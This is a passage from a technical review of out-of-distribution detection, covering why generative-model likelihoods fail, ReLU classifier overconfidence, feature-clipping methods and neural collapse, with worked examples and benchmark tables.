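The identity also explains why dividing by a second density can help. If r is a reference density, the average of log(p/r) over OOD inputs is KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p), because the entropy of q cancels. Serrà and colleagues used an image compressor as the reference, and Ren and colleagues used a model trained on randomly altered ID images. Each reference is a guess at q, like the background Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis score, and a bad guess can make detection worse. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as OOD, the compressor raised AUROC from 0.06 for the likelihood alone to 0.84. With the datasets swapped, it lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.77.

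### Typical sets

In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at zero, but practically no ID input lies near zero. Almost all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it, because the shell has so much more volume than the region around the centre. The typical set is the set of inputs whose log density is close to its average over ID data. For a tolerance δ, an input is typical if

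|log p(x) + H(p)| ≤ δ.

Information theorists define typicality for long sequences of independent draws, and a single input with thousands of nearly independent coordinates behaves much like such a sequence.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that ID inputs lie in the typical set and that a detector should reject inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. The paper reports that this test detects the OOD data in several cases where the plain likelihood had failed. In the Gaussian example, a typicality test with a false alarm rate of 5% accepts log densities within 77 nats of the average. OOD inputs are 553 nats away, so the test detects practically all of them.

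The test still reduces each input to one number, the log-likelihood, so it cannot detect OOD data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of ID data, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson observe in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Suppose the OOD inputs have a standard deviation of 0.8 as before, but every coordinate has mean 0.6, as if the images were brighter and had less contrast. Their squared length is then 3,072 ± 73, almost the same as for ID inputs, and the typicality test accepts 96% of them. The average of an input's coordinates would separate the two distributions perfectly, since it is close to 0.6 for OOD inputs and 0 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 in both cases.

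Kirichenko and colleagues also object that the test works on batches of inputs that are either all ID or all OOD, which users rarely have. Users can apply it to single inputs, but then they lose the extra accuracy from averaging over a batch.

### The choice of coordinates

The first section mentioned that a change of coordinates can make p uniform. Le Lan and Dinh prove the stronger result that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates that gives every input a density equal to that score. A change of coordinates can therefore produce any ranking of inputs by density, including the exact reverse of the original. They argue that whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it, and that density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle.

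The Gaussian example shows how much density scores depend on the coordinates. Suppose we describe each input by its length r and its direction, measuring directions by area on a sphere. This multiplies the density by r³⁰⁷¹ without changing the data or making the density any more or less accurate. OOD inputs scored 553 nats higher than ID inputs before the change. They now score 132 nats lower, and a density threshold detects practically all of them.

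Another of their examples uses coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels lie in a cube with sides of length 1, which has a thousandth of the volume. White and black pixels therefore have the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test singles out the white ones. Both tests reject a dark grey that is even rarer than white, though a viewer would hardly notice it.

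Because pixel values are integers, a model could give each exact image a probability, which a change of coordinates would not alter. However, Le Lan and Dinh argue that choosing which inputs to treat as identical introduces a similar arbitrariness.

This argument proves that a perfect density gives no guarantee without further assumptions. It doesn't explain why flows, autoencoders and PixelCNN all fail in the same direction on the same images in ordinary pixel coordinates.

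### Local pixel structure

Kirichenko and colleagues look for the cause inside the flow. Glow and similar models consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the pixel values, u, unchanged and transforms the rest, v, into

(v + t(u)) · exp(s(u)),

where small neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s. The volume term is the sum of the scales, so larger scales increase the likelihood. But they also make z longer, which reduces p_z(z), unless v + t(u) is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when −t(u) predicts v accurately, in other words when the layer can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

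In most images, a pixel's neighbours predict it well. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed digits to a flow trained only on clothing, its layers predicted the hidden pixels of the digits just as well. The scales were largest in areas of uniform colour, which are common in SVHN and MNIST. If the prediction errors were the only difference, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension would mean the errors for SVHN are about half those for CIFAR-10.

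They then made this kind of prediction harder, in one experiment by forcing the information in each coupling network through a narrow bottleneck. As the bottleneck shrank, the likelihood of MNIST digits fell below that of FashionMNIST clothing, which stayed the same. When the ID data were CelebA faces, the same change narrowed the likelihood gap, but SVHN images still scored slightly higher.

These results are hard to explain by entropy or pixel variance alone, because neither changes with the architecture. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity, only the divergence depends on the model. Low entropy allows OOD images to score higher, but whether they do depends on how well what the model learned about images in general applies to them.

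Coupling layers are not essential to this failure, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have none and still assign higher density to the wrong images. But PixelCNN, like coupling layers, predicts each pixel from others, so Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation probably extends to it in a more general form.

### High density with little probability

Kamkari and colleagues address the second part of the puzzle, which is why models never generate the images to which they assign such high densities. Probability is density times volume, so a region with very high density can have almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

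They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component is a flat disc, with standard deviations σ, σ and ε, where ε is much smaller than σ. The OOD component is a thin needle, with standard deviations ε, σ and ε, and has a small share δ of the probability. The density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc roughly when ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, it is ten times higher, although only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

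The disc is effectively two-dimensional and the needle one-dimensional, but the effective dimensions of images can differ by far more than one. If the OOD component is thin in k additional directions, the ratio of the densities is about δ(σ/ε)^k. With σ/ε = 10 and k = 100, the OOD component's density is still 10¹⁰ times higher when δ is 10⁻⁹⁰, which is so small that no one would ever see a sample from that component.

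This explains the direction of the failure. A model can assign a high density to simple images while using very little of the total probability. If the OOD images varied in more directions than the ID images, assigning them a high density would require a large share of the probability, and the model would often generate them.

The local intrinsic dimension of an input is the number of directions in which the model's density extends around it. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate it by counting the directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the image. Their detector accepts an input only if its likelihood and intrinsic dimension are both high. They tested it with flows and with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The table gives AUROC.

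| ID data | OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on SVHN and MNIST is strong evidence that these images lie in thin regions of the model's density, but the evidence for faces is weaker. The figures for the combined detector are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false alarm rate, which a designer could find only with OOD data. Choosing thresholds this way guarantees that the combined AUROC is never lower than that of the likelihood alone.

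Intrinsic dimension and entropy are closely related, since confining a distribution to fewer directions lowers its entropy. But a detector can use the intrinsic dimension without knowing q, because it is defined for a single input rather than, like entropy, for a whole distribution.

### Whether the model is at fault

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a perfect density model would fail too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath say it would not, and blame errors in the estimated density. They dispute the typical-set hypothesis because it assumes that the relevant OOD images lie where the true density of ID images is high.

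If no image could be both a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, the true ID density would be zero on every house number. For a perfect model, KL(q‖p) would then be infinite, and house numbers would have the lowest possible score. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this and concede that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

Even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap, as Le Lan and Dinh reply, but the overlap is far too small to matter. Suppose the ID data are photographs plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the photograph closest to some house number differs from it by 0.1 in every value. The noise would have to deviate by ten standard deviations in all 3,072 values, so the true density at the house number is more than 100,000 nats below that of an ordinary photograph. Glow's estimate for house numbers is about 2,290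 nats above that of an ordinary photograph. Zhang and colleagues are therefore probably right that the estimated densities of house numbers are far too high.

Kamkari and colleagues also think that the supports are disjoint, but they reject poor fit as the cause. They compared OOD images with images generated by the model, for which the model's density is exact by definition. A flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned clearly lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST digits. A density threshold can therefore fail on realistic images even when there is no estimation error. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, similarly argue that the failure of a likelihood test does not by itself show that the model is badly calibrated.

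But the experiment with generated images concerns the model's distribution, and the distribution of real clothing photographs may have no such thin regions of high density. Kamkari and colleagues say that the model can differ from the true density on a set of very small volume. Despite their different conclusions, then, both sides agree that the model's density is wrong on the OOD images, and that the error involves so little probability that the model can still fit the ID data well.

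This also explains why training does not remove the error. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another density with the same values on all the training examples and arbitrarily high values on the OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues also explicitly trained flows to give one collection of images high likelihoods and another low ones, and the flows learned to do so. Maximising the likelihood of ID images does not require flows to make this distinction.

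### Diffusion models and learned representations

Better generative models have not removed the problem. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and found that it still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still treats the failure in flows as an entropy problem.

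*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) uses a diffusion model to test typicality in a new way. Its statistic is the squared length of the gradient of log p at the input, divided by the sum of the downward curvature of log p over all coordinates. The numerator and denominator have the same average over ID data, so typical inputs should have values near 1. In the Gaussian example, the statistic is the squared length of the input divided by 3,072, which is 1 ± 0.03 for ID inputs and 0.64 ± 0.02 for OOD inputs. Because raw values are not comparable across datasets and models, the detector rejects inputs whose values are rare among ID data.

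This requires far fewer evaluations of the diffusion model than most earlier methods. But in the Gaussian example the statistic depends only on an input's length, so it also fails to detect the brighter, lower-contrast inputs that passed the typicality test. Barkley and colleagues report that results on images depend strongly on the diffusion model's training data.

Another approach is to estimate the density of features instead of pixels, which Kirichenko and colleagues tried in 2020 with features from a network trained on ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN detected the other datasets almost perfectly, but a flow trained on the features of CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.73. Each image had 1,792 feature values, not many fewer than its 3,072 pixel values, so high dimension alone can't explain why the likelihood fails in pixel space.

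Ding and colleagues apply diffusion models to features of ImageNet photographs and average the results over four OOD collections. The table compares the models' likelihood with the nearest-neighbour score on the same features. Three networks, called encoders, compute the features, and all three learned from images without labels.

| Encoder | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, nearest neighbour | FPR95, likelihood | FPR95, nearest neighbour |
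|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 80.2% | 77.4% |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 32.2% | 30.5% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood fails because it is computed in image space, not because it is inherently flawed. The table supports this only in part. The encoder matters far more than the score, and a diffusion model does no better on average than measuring the distance to nearby training examples. With MAE features, the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.41 on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, so the original failure can recur in a learned representation.

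MAE and DINO have the same architecture and the same training images, so the difference between them must come from how they were trained. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, and local structure is useful for this task, as it is for coupling layers. DINO learns to give similar features to different views of the same image, which favours information about what the image shows. DINOv2 does better than DINO, but it also learned from far more images, some of which may resemble the OOD collections.

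Choosing a representation in which ID features follow a simple, known distribution does not help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two inputs, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. An encoder could therefore produce Gaussian ID features and still place a house number closer to the centre than a photograph of a dog.

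## Classifier outputs far from the training data

Scores computed from a classifier's outputs can get worse at detecting OOD inputs as those inputs move farther from the training data. In the example of two Gaussian classes on a line, MSP kept rising as an input moved away from both classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the same happens in almost every direction for a very large class of neural networks.

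### Why confidence tends to 1

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is on when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class. Each of the finitely many patterns of on and off units gives one such function. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a convex region, because each unit's state imposes one linear inequality. The network is therefore piecewise affine, and it remains so with convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

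Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t moves it along a ray from the origin. A ray can't leave a convex region and return to it, so with finitely many regions it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

t·(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest slope v_k · x takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t. Its softmax probability is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes, which tends to 1.

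The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region and that inputs can be arbitrarily large. It then holds for almost every direction, and the exceptions are those in which two classes tie for the largest slope. It assumes nothing about the training data. It does not cover networks that apply layer normalisation just before the class outputs, as many transformers do, because the normalisation keeps the feature vectors of all inputs at a similar length and so keeps the logits bounded.

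Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Confidence is 0.993 at distance 10, and at distance 40 it is within about 2 in a billion of 1. With 1,000 classes and the same gap between the top logit and each of the others, confidence is only 0.13 at distance 10, but it is within about 2 in a million of 1 at distance 40. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only delays the approach to 1. With a constant of 10, the two-class network reaches 0.993 at distance 100.

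Radial basis function networks can avoid the problem. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from the data, these functions are all close to zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probability of each of the K classes then tends to 1/K.

### The energy score and ensembles

When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy score almost equals that logit, so it eventually changes almost linearly with distance along the ray. If the two logits in the example are 0.5t and 0 at distance t, the energy score is 5.0 at distance 10 and 20.0 at distance 40, so a detector rates the input as increasingly similar to ID data. If the logits are −0.5t and −t, the gap between them and the MSP are unchanged, but the energy scores at the same distances are −5.0 and −20.0, so the detector rejects the input.

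The largest logit usually rises. Training with the standard cross-entropy loss does not change the sum of the classes' weight vectors in the last layer, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The slopes of the logits then add up to about zero, so the largest slope must be positive.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to other uncertainty measures, including those that combine several networks. Ulmer and Cinà let one input value grow while the others stay fixed, as might happen if a hospital records one blood test in the wrong unit. If V has no zero entries in the region that the input finally enters, MSP and the entropy of the predicted probabilities converge to fixed values. So do the variance of the predictions across an ensemble and the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree.

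A classifier's output can be fixed far from the training data and still be uncertain. Suppose an ensemble has five networks, each of which assigns probability 1 to one class far from the data. If all five choose the same class, the entropy of their average prediction is zero and an entropy-based detector accepts the input. If they split three to two, the entropy is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, and the detector probably rejects it. An ensemble therefore detects inputs far from the data only where its networks happen to disagree.

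In experiments on points arranged in two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant uncertainty extending outwards from the data. An ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ had less of this problem. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

### Bounding confidence with a density model

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, change the classifier so that its confidence must fall far from the data. Its output is a weighted average of the network's softmax probability s_k(x) and the uniform probability 1/K:

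P(class k | x) = [p̂(x)·s_k(x) + λ·q̂(x)/K] / [p̂(x) + λ·q̂(x)].

Here p̂ and q̂ are estimates of the ID and OOD densities, and λ = π/(1 − π) is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs. Whatever the network's softmax output, this implies

P(class k | x) ≤ (1/K)·[1 + ((K − 1)/λ)·p̂(x)/q̂(x)].

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and every Gaussian in q̂ is wider than every Gaussian in p̂, so p̂/q̂ goes to zero as the distance from the training data grows. For any ε above zero, the theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K. For example, let p̂ be N(0,1) and q̂ be a normal distribution with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. With ten classes and λ = 1, confidence is at most 0.11 for every input more than 3.7 from the mean.

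A similar bound covers every input in a ball around a given point. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed, for each, the largest ball in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence can't exceed 11%. They then searched these balls for images that fool other detectors. Every ball contained an image that an ordinary classifier gave higher confidence than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The result was the same for a classifier trained with outlier exposure, a method that trains the classifier to be uncertain on a large collection of other images.

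The method needs outlier images to estimate q̂, and Meinke and Hein used a collection of 80 million small images. In their table, the method raises test error from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, although they report no loss in accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC is 0.942, slightly below the 0.953 of outlier exposure. The guarantee is also weak for near OOD data, where p̂/q̂ may be large.

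A later method, ProoD, from *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), matches outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 in accuracy (95.6%) and AUROC against CIFAR-100 (0.96). It also guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.42, which is worse than chance, if an adversary slightly alters the OOD images. Outlier exposure has no such guarantee.

### Whether the limit matters for images

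Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't move arbitrarily far along a ray. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, but their experiments suggest that the problem remains. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, more than 98% still received over 95% confidence from each of the four networks they tested.

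These are valid images, but they no longer lie on the original ray. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness. The experiment shows that confident errors are easy to find within the box, but not that the limit in the theorem causes them.

Hein and colleagues also tried to remove these errors by training networks to give low confidence throughout a neighbourhood of each noise image. The share of confident errors on the scaled and clipped images fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN. Without clipping, scaling the images by a larger factor still made the retrained networks confident, as the theorem predicts.

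Experiments on real data suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches and unfamiliar product reviews. The more easily a separate model could tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. This constant is the best prediction a network could make if it ignored its input. For a classifier with K equally common classes, it is a probability of 1/K for each class.

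They trace this to the features. Training inputs produce features in the directions that the next layer's weights amplify most. OOD features lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. Müller and Hein also found that OOD images often produce short feature vectors. These short vectors caused errors in the Mahalanobis score, but they help MSP by bringing the logits closer together.

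The two results are compatible because the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues considers only inputs of length at most 1. Its networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input exactly doubles the logits, and a large enough multiple of any OOD input receives high confidence unless two classes tie. Kang and colleagues also find that a network's outputs do not drift towards a constant on inputs designed to fool it.

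In Hein and colleagues' own experiments, average confidence was also lower on real OOD images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 on ID images and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four other image collections. But the confidence scores of the two groups overlap so much that FPR95 is still between 67% and 78%. This overlap is therefore the main difficulty for natural images, while the limit matters more for adversarial inputs and measurements with no fixed range.

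### Clipping large activations

Even if OOD features are shorter on average, a few of their entries can be unusually large. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They replace each feature value z with min(z, c) before computing the logits, with c set so that 90% of ID feature values lie below it. This caps the logits, so the energy score can't grow without limit along a ray. The score may still level off at a value high enough for the detector to accept the input.

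Their analysis treats each ID feature as max(0, z), where z comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For OOD data, the typical value differs from feature to feature, and a few features have very high ones. They represent this with a skewed distribution whose right side is wider than its left by a ratio of (1 − ε) to (1 + ε), where ε is negative. Clipping lowers the average of a feature by its average excess over c. With u = (c − μ)/[(1 − ε)σ], and φ and Φ the density and cumulative distribution of N(0,1), this reduction is

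(1 − ε)²·σ·φ(u) − (1 − ε)·(c − μ)·[1 − Φ(u)].

Setting ε = 0 gives the formula for ID data. The table shows the reduction for μ = 0.5 and c = 1.

| Feature values | σ | ε | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 | 0 | 0.042 |
| OOD, skewed | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.137 |
| OOD, skewed and more variable | 1 | −0.4 | 0.481 |
| OOD, less variable than ID | 0.3 | 0 | 0.006 |

Clipping lowers OOD features more than ID features if the OOD features are more skewed or more variable. If the OOD features vary less, as in the last row, clipping lowers the ID features more and can make detection worse.

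To extend the result to the logits, Sun and colleagues assume that the weights of each class have a positive sum. They say this loses no generality, since adding the same constant to all the weights doesn't change the predicted probabilities. But it does change the energy score, which is the score they mainly use. The argument also compares only averages, so, like Morteza and Li's theorem, it doesn't give an error rate.

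On ImageNet, clipping reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%, averaged over four OOD collections. The result depended on the clipping level. Clipping at the 99th percentile of ID values gave 44.6%. Clipping at the 65th removed too much information about the ID classes and gave 74.6%, which is worse than no clipping.

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the large values. It rescales each feature using the mean and variance from the training data, which may not match those of OOD data. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of OOD images, the unusual pattern disappeared. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation show a similar pattern, and clipping helps them too, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

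### Later tests and rival explanations

ReAct led to other methods that reshape features. ASH sets all but the largest features to zero, and its ASH-S version also multiplies the remaining features by a scaling factor. SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), keeps every feature and multiplies each by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of the features and Q_p is the sum of those above a chosen percentile. If the largest features make up 50% of the total for an ID image and 60% for an OOD image, the factors are 7.4 and 5.3, so scaling increases the ID logits more.

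SCALE's theory predicts this advantage, for some percentile, if the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID features than for OOD features. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked this condition in four standard benchmark settings and found that it fails in three. The table gives FPR95 from their comparison. The first four columns are those settings, all with ResNets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ConvNeXt and ViT are newer networks trained on ImageNet.

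| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 48.2% | 56.3% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| ReAct | 51.1% | 54.9% | 42.1% | 42.5% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| ASH-S | 77.5% | 54.3% | 38.2% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| SCALE | 71.8% | 54.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| RAS | 40.2% | 52.3% | 36.7% | 40.9% | 45.3% | 55.2% |

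SCALE improves on the energy score in three of the first four settings, so it must help in at least two where its condition fails. The theory therefore doesn't explain all of its success. On CIFAR-10, both ReAct and SCALE make detection worse.

ASH-S and SCALE have a clearer problem on ConvNeXt and ViT, whose final features can be negative. Q can then be close to zero or negative, so the scaling factor is no longer meaningful. *CORE* (2026) also reports that ASH fails on ViT, and attributes this to features that are spread evenly instead of being mostly zero. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes computing SCALE's factor from absolute values, which keeps the ratio at 1 or above. ReAct's model also assumes that features are never negative, yet clipping helps considerably on both ConvNeXt and ViT.

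RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's own method, replaces an input's largest feature with the average largest feature in ID data, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. This keeps only the order of the features and discards their sizes. Its good results suggest that much of the useful information lies in which features are large, and that their exact sizes often distort the energy score. Guglielmo and Masana also find that it helps to raise some features as well as lower others, whereas ReAct's theory covers only lowering.

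*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes another source of error. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. If two inputs differ only in these directions, they have the same logits, but clipping their features can make the logits differ. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth detected near-OOD data better when they removed the directions with little effect on the logits before reshaping the features.

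More general accounts derive the reshaping rule from an assumption about q. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) searches for the rule that maximises the average difference between the top logits of ID and OOD data. When the search uses OOD examples, the result closely resembles earlier hand-designed rules. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure of how well features separate ID from OOD data, and recovers properties of existing rules by assuming different OOD distributions. On this view, clipping at c is a guess about q, like the background Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis score. This would explain why no reshaping rule is best in every column of the table.

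## Class labels and the geometry of features

ReAct and similar methods change a network's features after training. Training matters more, because it determines where ID inputs lie in feature space and how much of that space they leave empty. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described the arrangement that a classifier's features approach when training continues long after the classifier fits the training labels, and called it neural collapse.

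### Neural collapse

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) summarise neural collapse as four properties. Each has a numerical measure, and lower values mean stronger collapse.

- NC1: the features of each class concentrate around the class mean, so the spread within classes vanishes.
- NC2: the class means lie equally far from the overall mean and as far as possible from each other. They form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.
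- NC3: the weight vector of each class in the last layer points in the same direction as the class mean.
- NC4: the classifier always chooses the class with the nearest mean.

A simplex of K class means spans K − 1 dimensions. If a network with 512 features learns ten classes, the means span 9 dimensions, and ID data barely use the other 503. With 1,000 classes, 512 features are too few for a regular simplex.

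The means of three classes can be drawn on a sheet of paper as the corners of an equilateral triangle, each one unit from the centre. Every ID feature lies almost exactly on a corner. An OOD input that has little in common with any class may produce a feature near the centre. If it activates a combination of features that no class uses, its feature lies above or below the paper. Neither outcome is guaranteed, because neural collapse describes only ID data. The features of an unfamiliar wolf might land exactly on the corner for dogs, and then no score computed from those features could detect the wolf as OOD.

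The table gives four scores for a feature on a corner and for three possible OOD features. The weight vectors are five times the class means. The last column is the share of the feature vector's length that lies in the plane of the paper.

| Position of the feature | MSP | Energy score | Distance to nearest mean | Share in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a corner, like ID data | 0.999 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
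| Near the centre (0.1 towards a corner, 0.1 above the paper) | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Two units above a corner | 0.999 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| In the plane, twice as far out as a corner | 1.000 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

MSP and the energy score detect only the feature near the centre, because height above the paper has no effect on the logits. Distance to the nearest mean detects all three.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes two detectors that use this geometry directly. *NECO* (2023) measures the share of a feature's length that lies in the main subspace of the ID features, as in the last column. Liu and Qin's detector, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023), combines a feature's length with how well it lines up with the classifier's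 weights. The length helps catch features near the centre, and the alignment catches those far above the paper. Neither method rejects the feature in the last row, which is long and points straight at a class.

NECO's results depend heavily on where the OOD features lie. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested NECO on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. NECO missed 17.5% of textures but 83.5% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist, which suggests that the features of unfamiliar species mostly lie in the subspace of the known classes. Real ID features also scatter more than the drawing implies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on the training data but not on the test data, and the scatter of new ID inputs sets a detector's threshold.

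### Evidence that collapse helps detection

Harun and colleagues wanted one network both to detect inputs from unfamiliar classes and to provide features from which a new classifier could learn those classes. They expected collapse to help detection but make the features less useful for learning new classes, so they assigned the two tasks to different layers.

Their network has an encoder followed by a projector. The encoder has a penalty that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the training batch, which works against collapse. They also replaced the encoder's batch normalisation. The projector encourages collapse by using two layers whose fixed weights form a simplex and scaling their output to length one. They trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and measured FPR95 with the energy score, averaged over eight OOD collections. To measure transfer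 error, they trained a small classifier on the features to recognise the OOD collections' own classes.

| Network | Features | NC1 | NC4 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 0.77 | 37.5 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 5.4 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 0.3 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 1.11 | 31.4 | 97.4% | 49.4% |
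| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.76 | 10.7 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.34 | 0.5 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-T | ordinary network | 2.47 | 1.0 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| ViT-T | encoder | 5.77 | 2.3 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-T | projector | 2.75 | 1.1 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, detects OOD inputs better and transfers worse. Harun and colleagues found the same pattern across the layers of a VGG17, where stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (0.60).

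The comparison with ordinary networks is less clear. The ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the encoder by NC1, which Harun and colleagues call the dominant indicator of collapse, yet its FPR95 is higher and no better than an uninformative score's. The same is true of ResNet18. The ViT-T projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-T but has a lower FPR95. The order by NC4 matches the order by FPR95 for the VGG17 and ResNet18 rows, but not for the ViT-T rows.

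In another of their experiments, a projector with one layer instead of two produced slightly more collapse (an NC1 of 0.375 against 0.393) but much worse detection (an FPR95 of 87.4% against 65.1%). So the design of the projector must affect detection in some way that NC1 doesn't measure. Harun and colleagues prove that the entropy of the features falls without limit as classes shrink to points, which explains why their penalty prevents collapse. Their theory doesn't explain the projector's effect or show that collapse improves detection, and they call for a deeper theory of how the two are related.

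### Evidence that collapse harms detection

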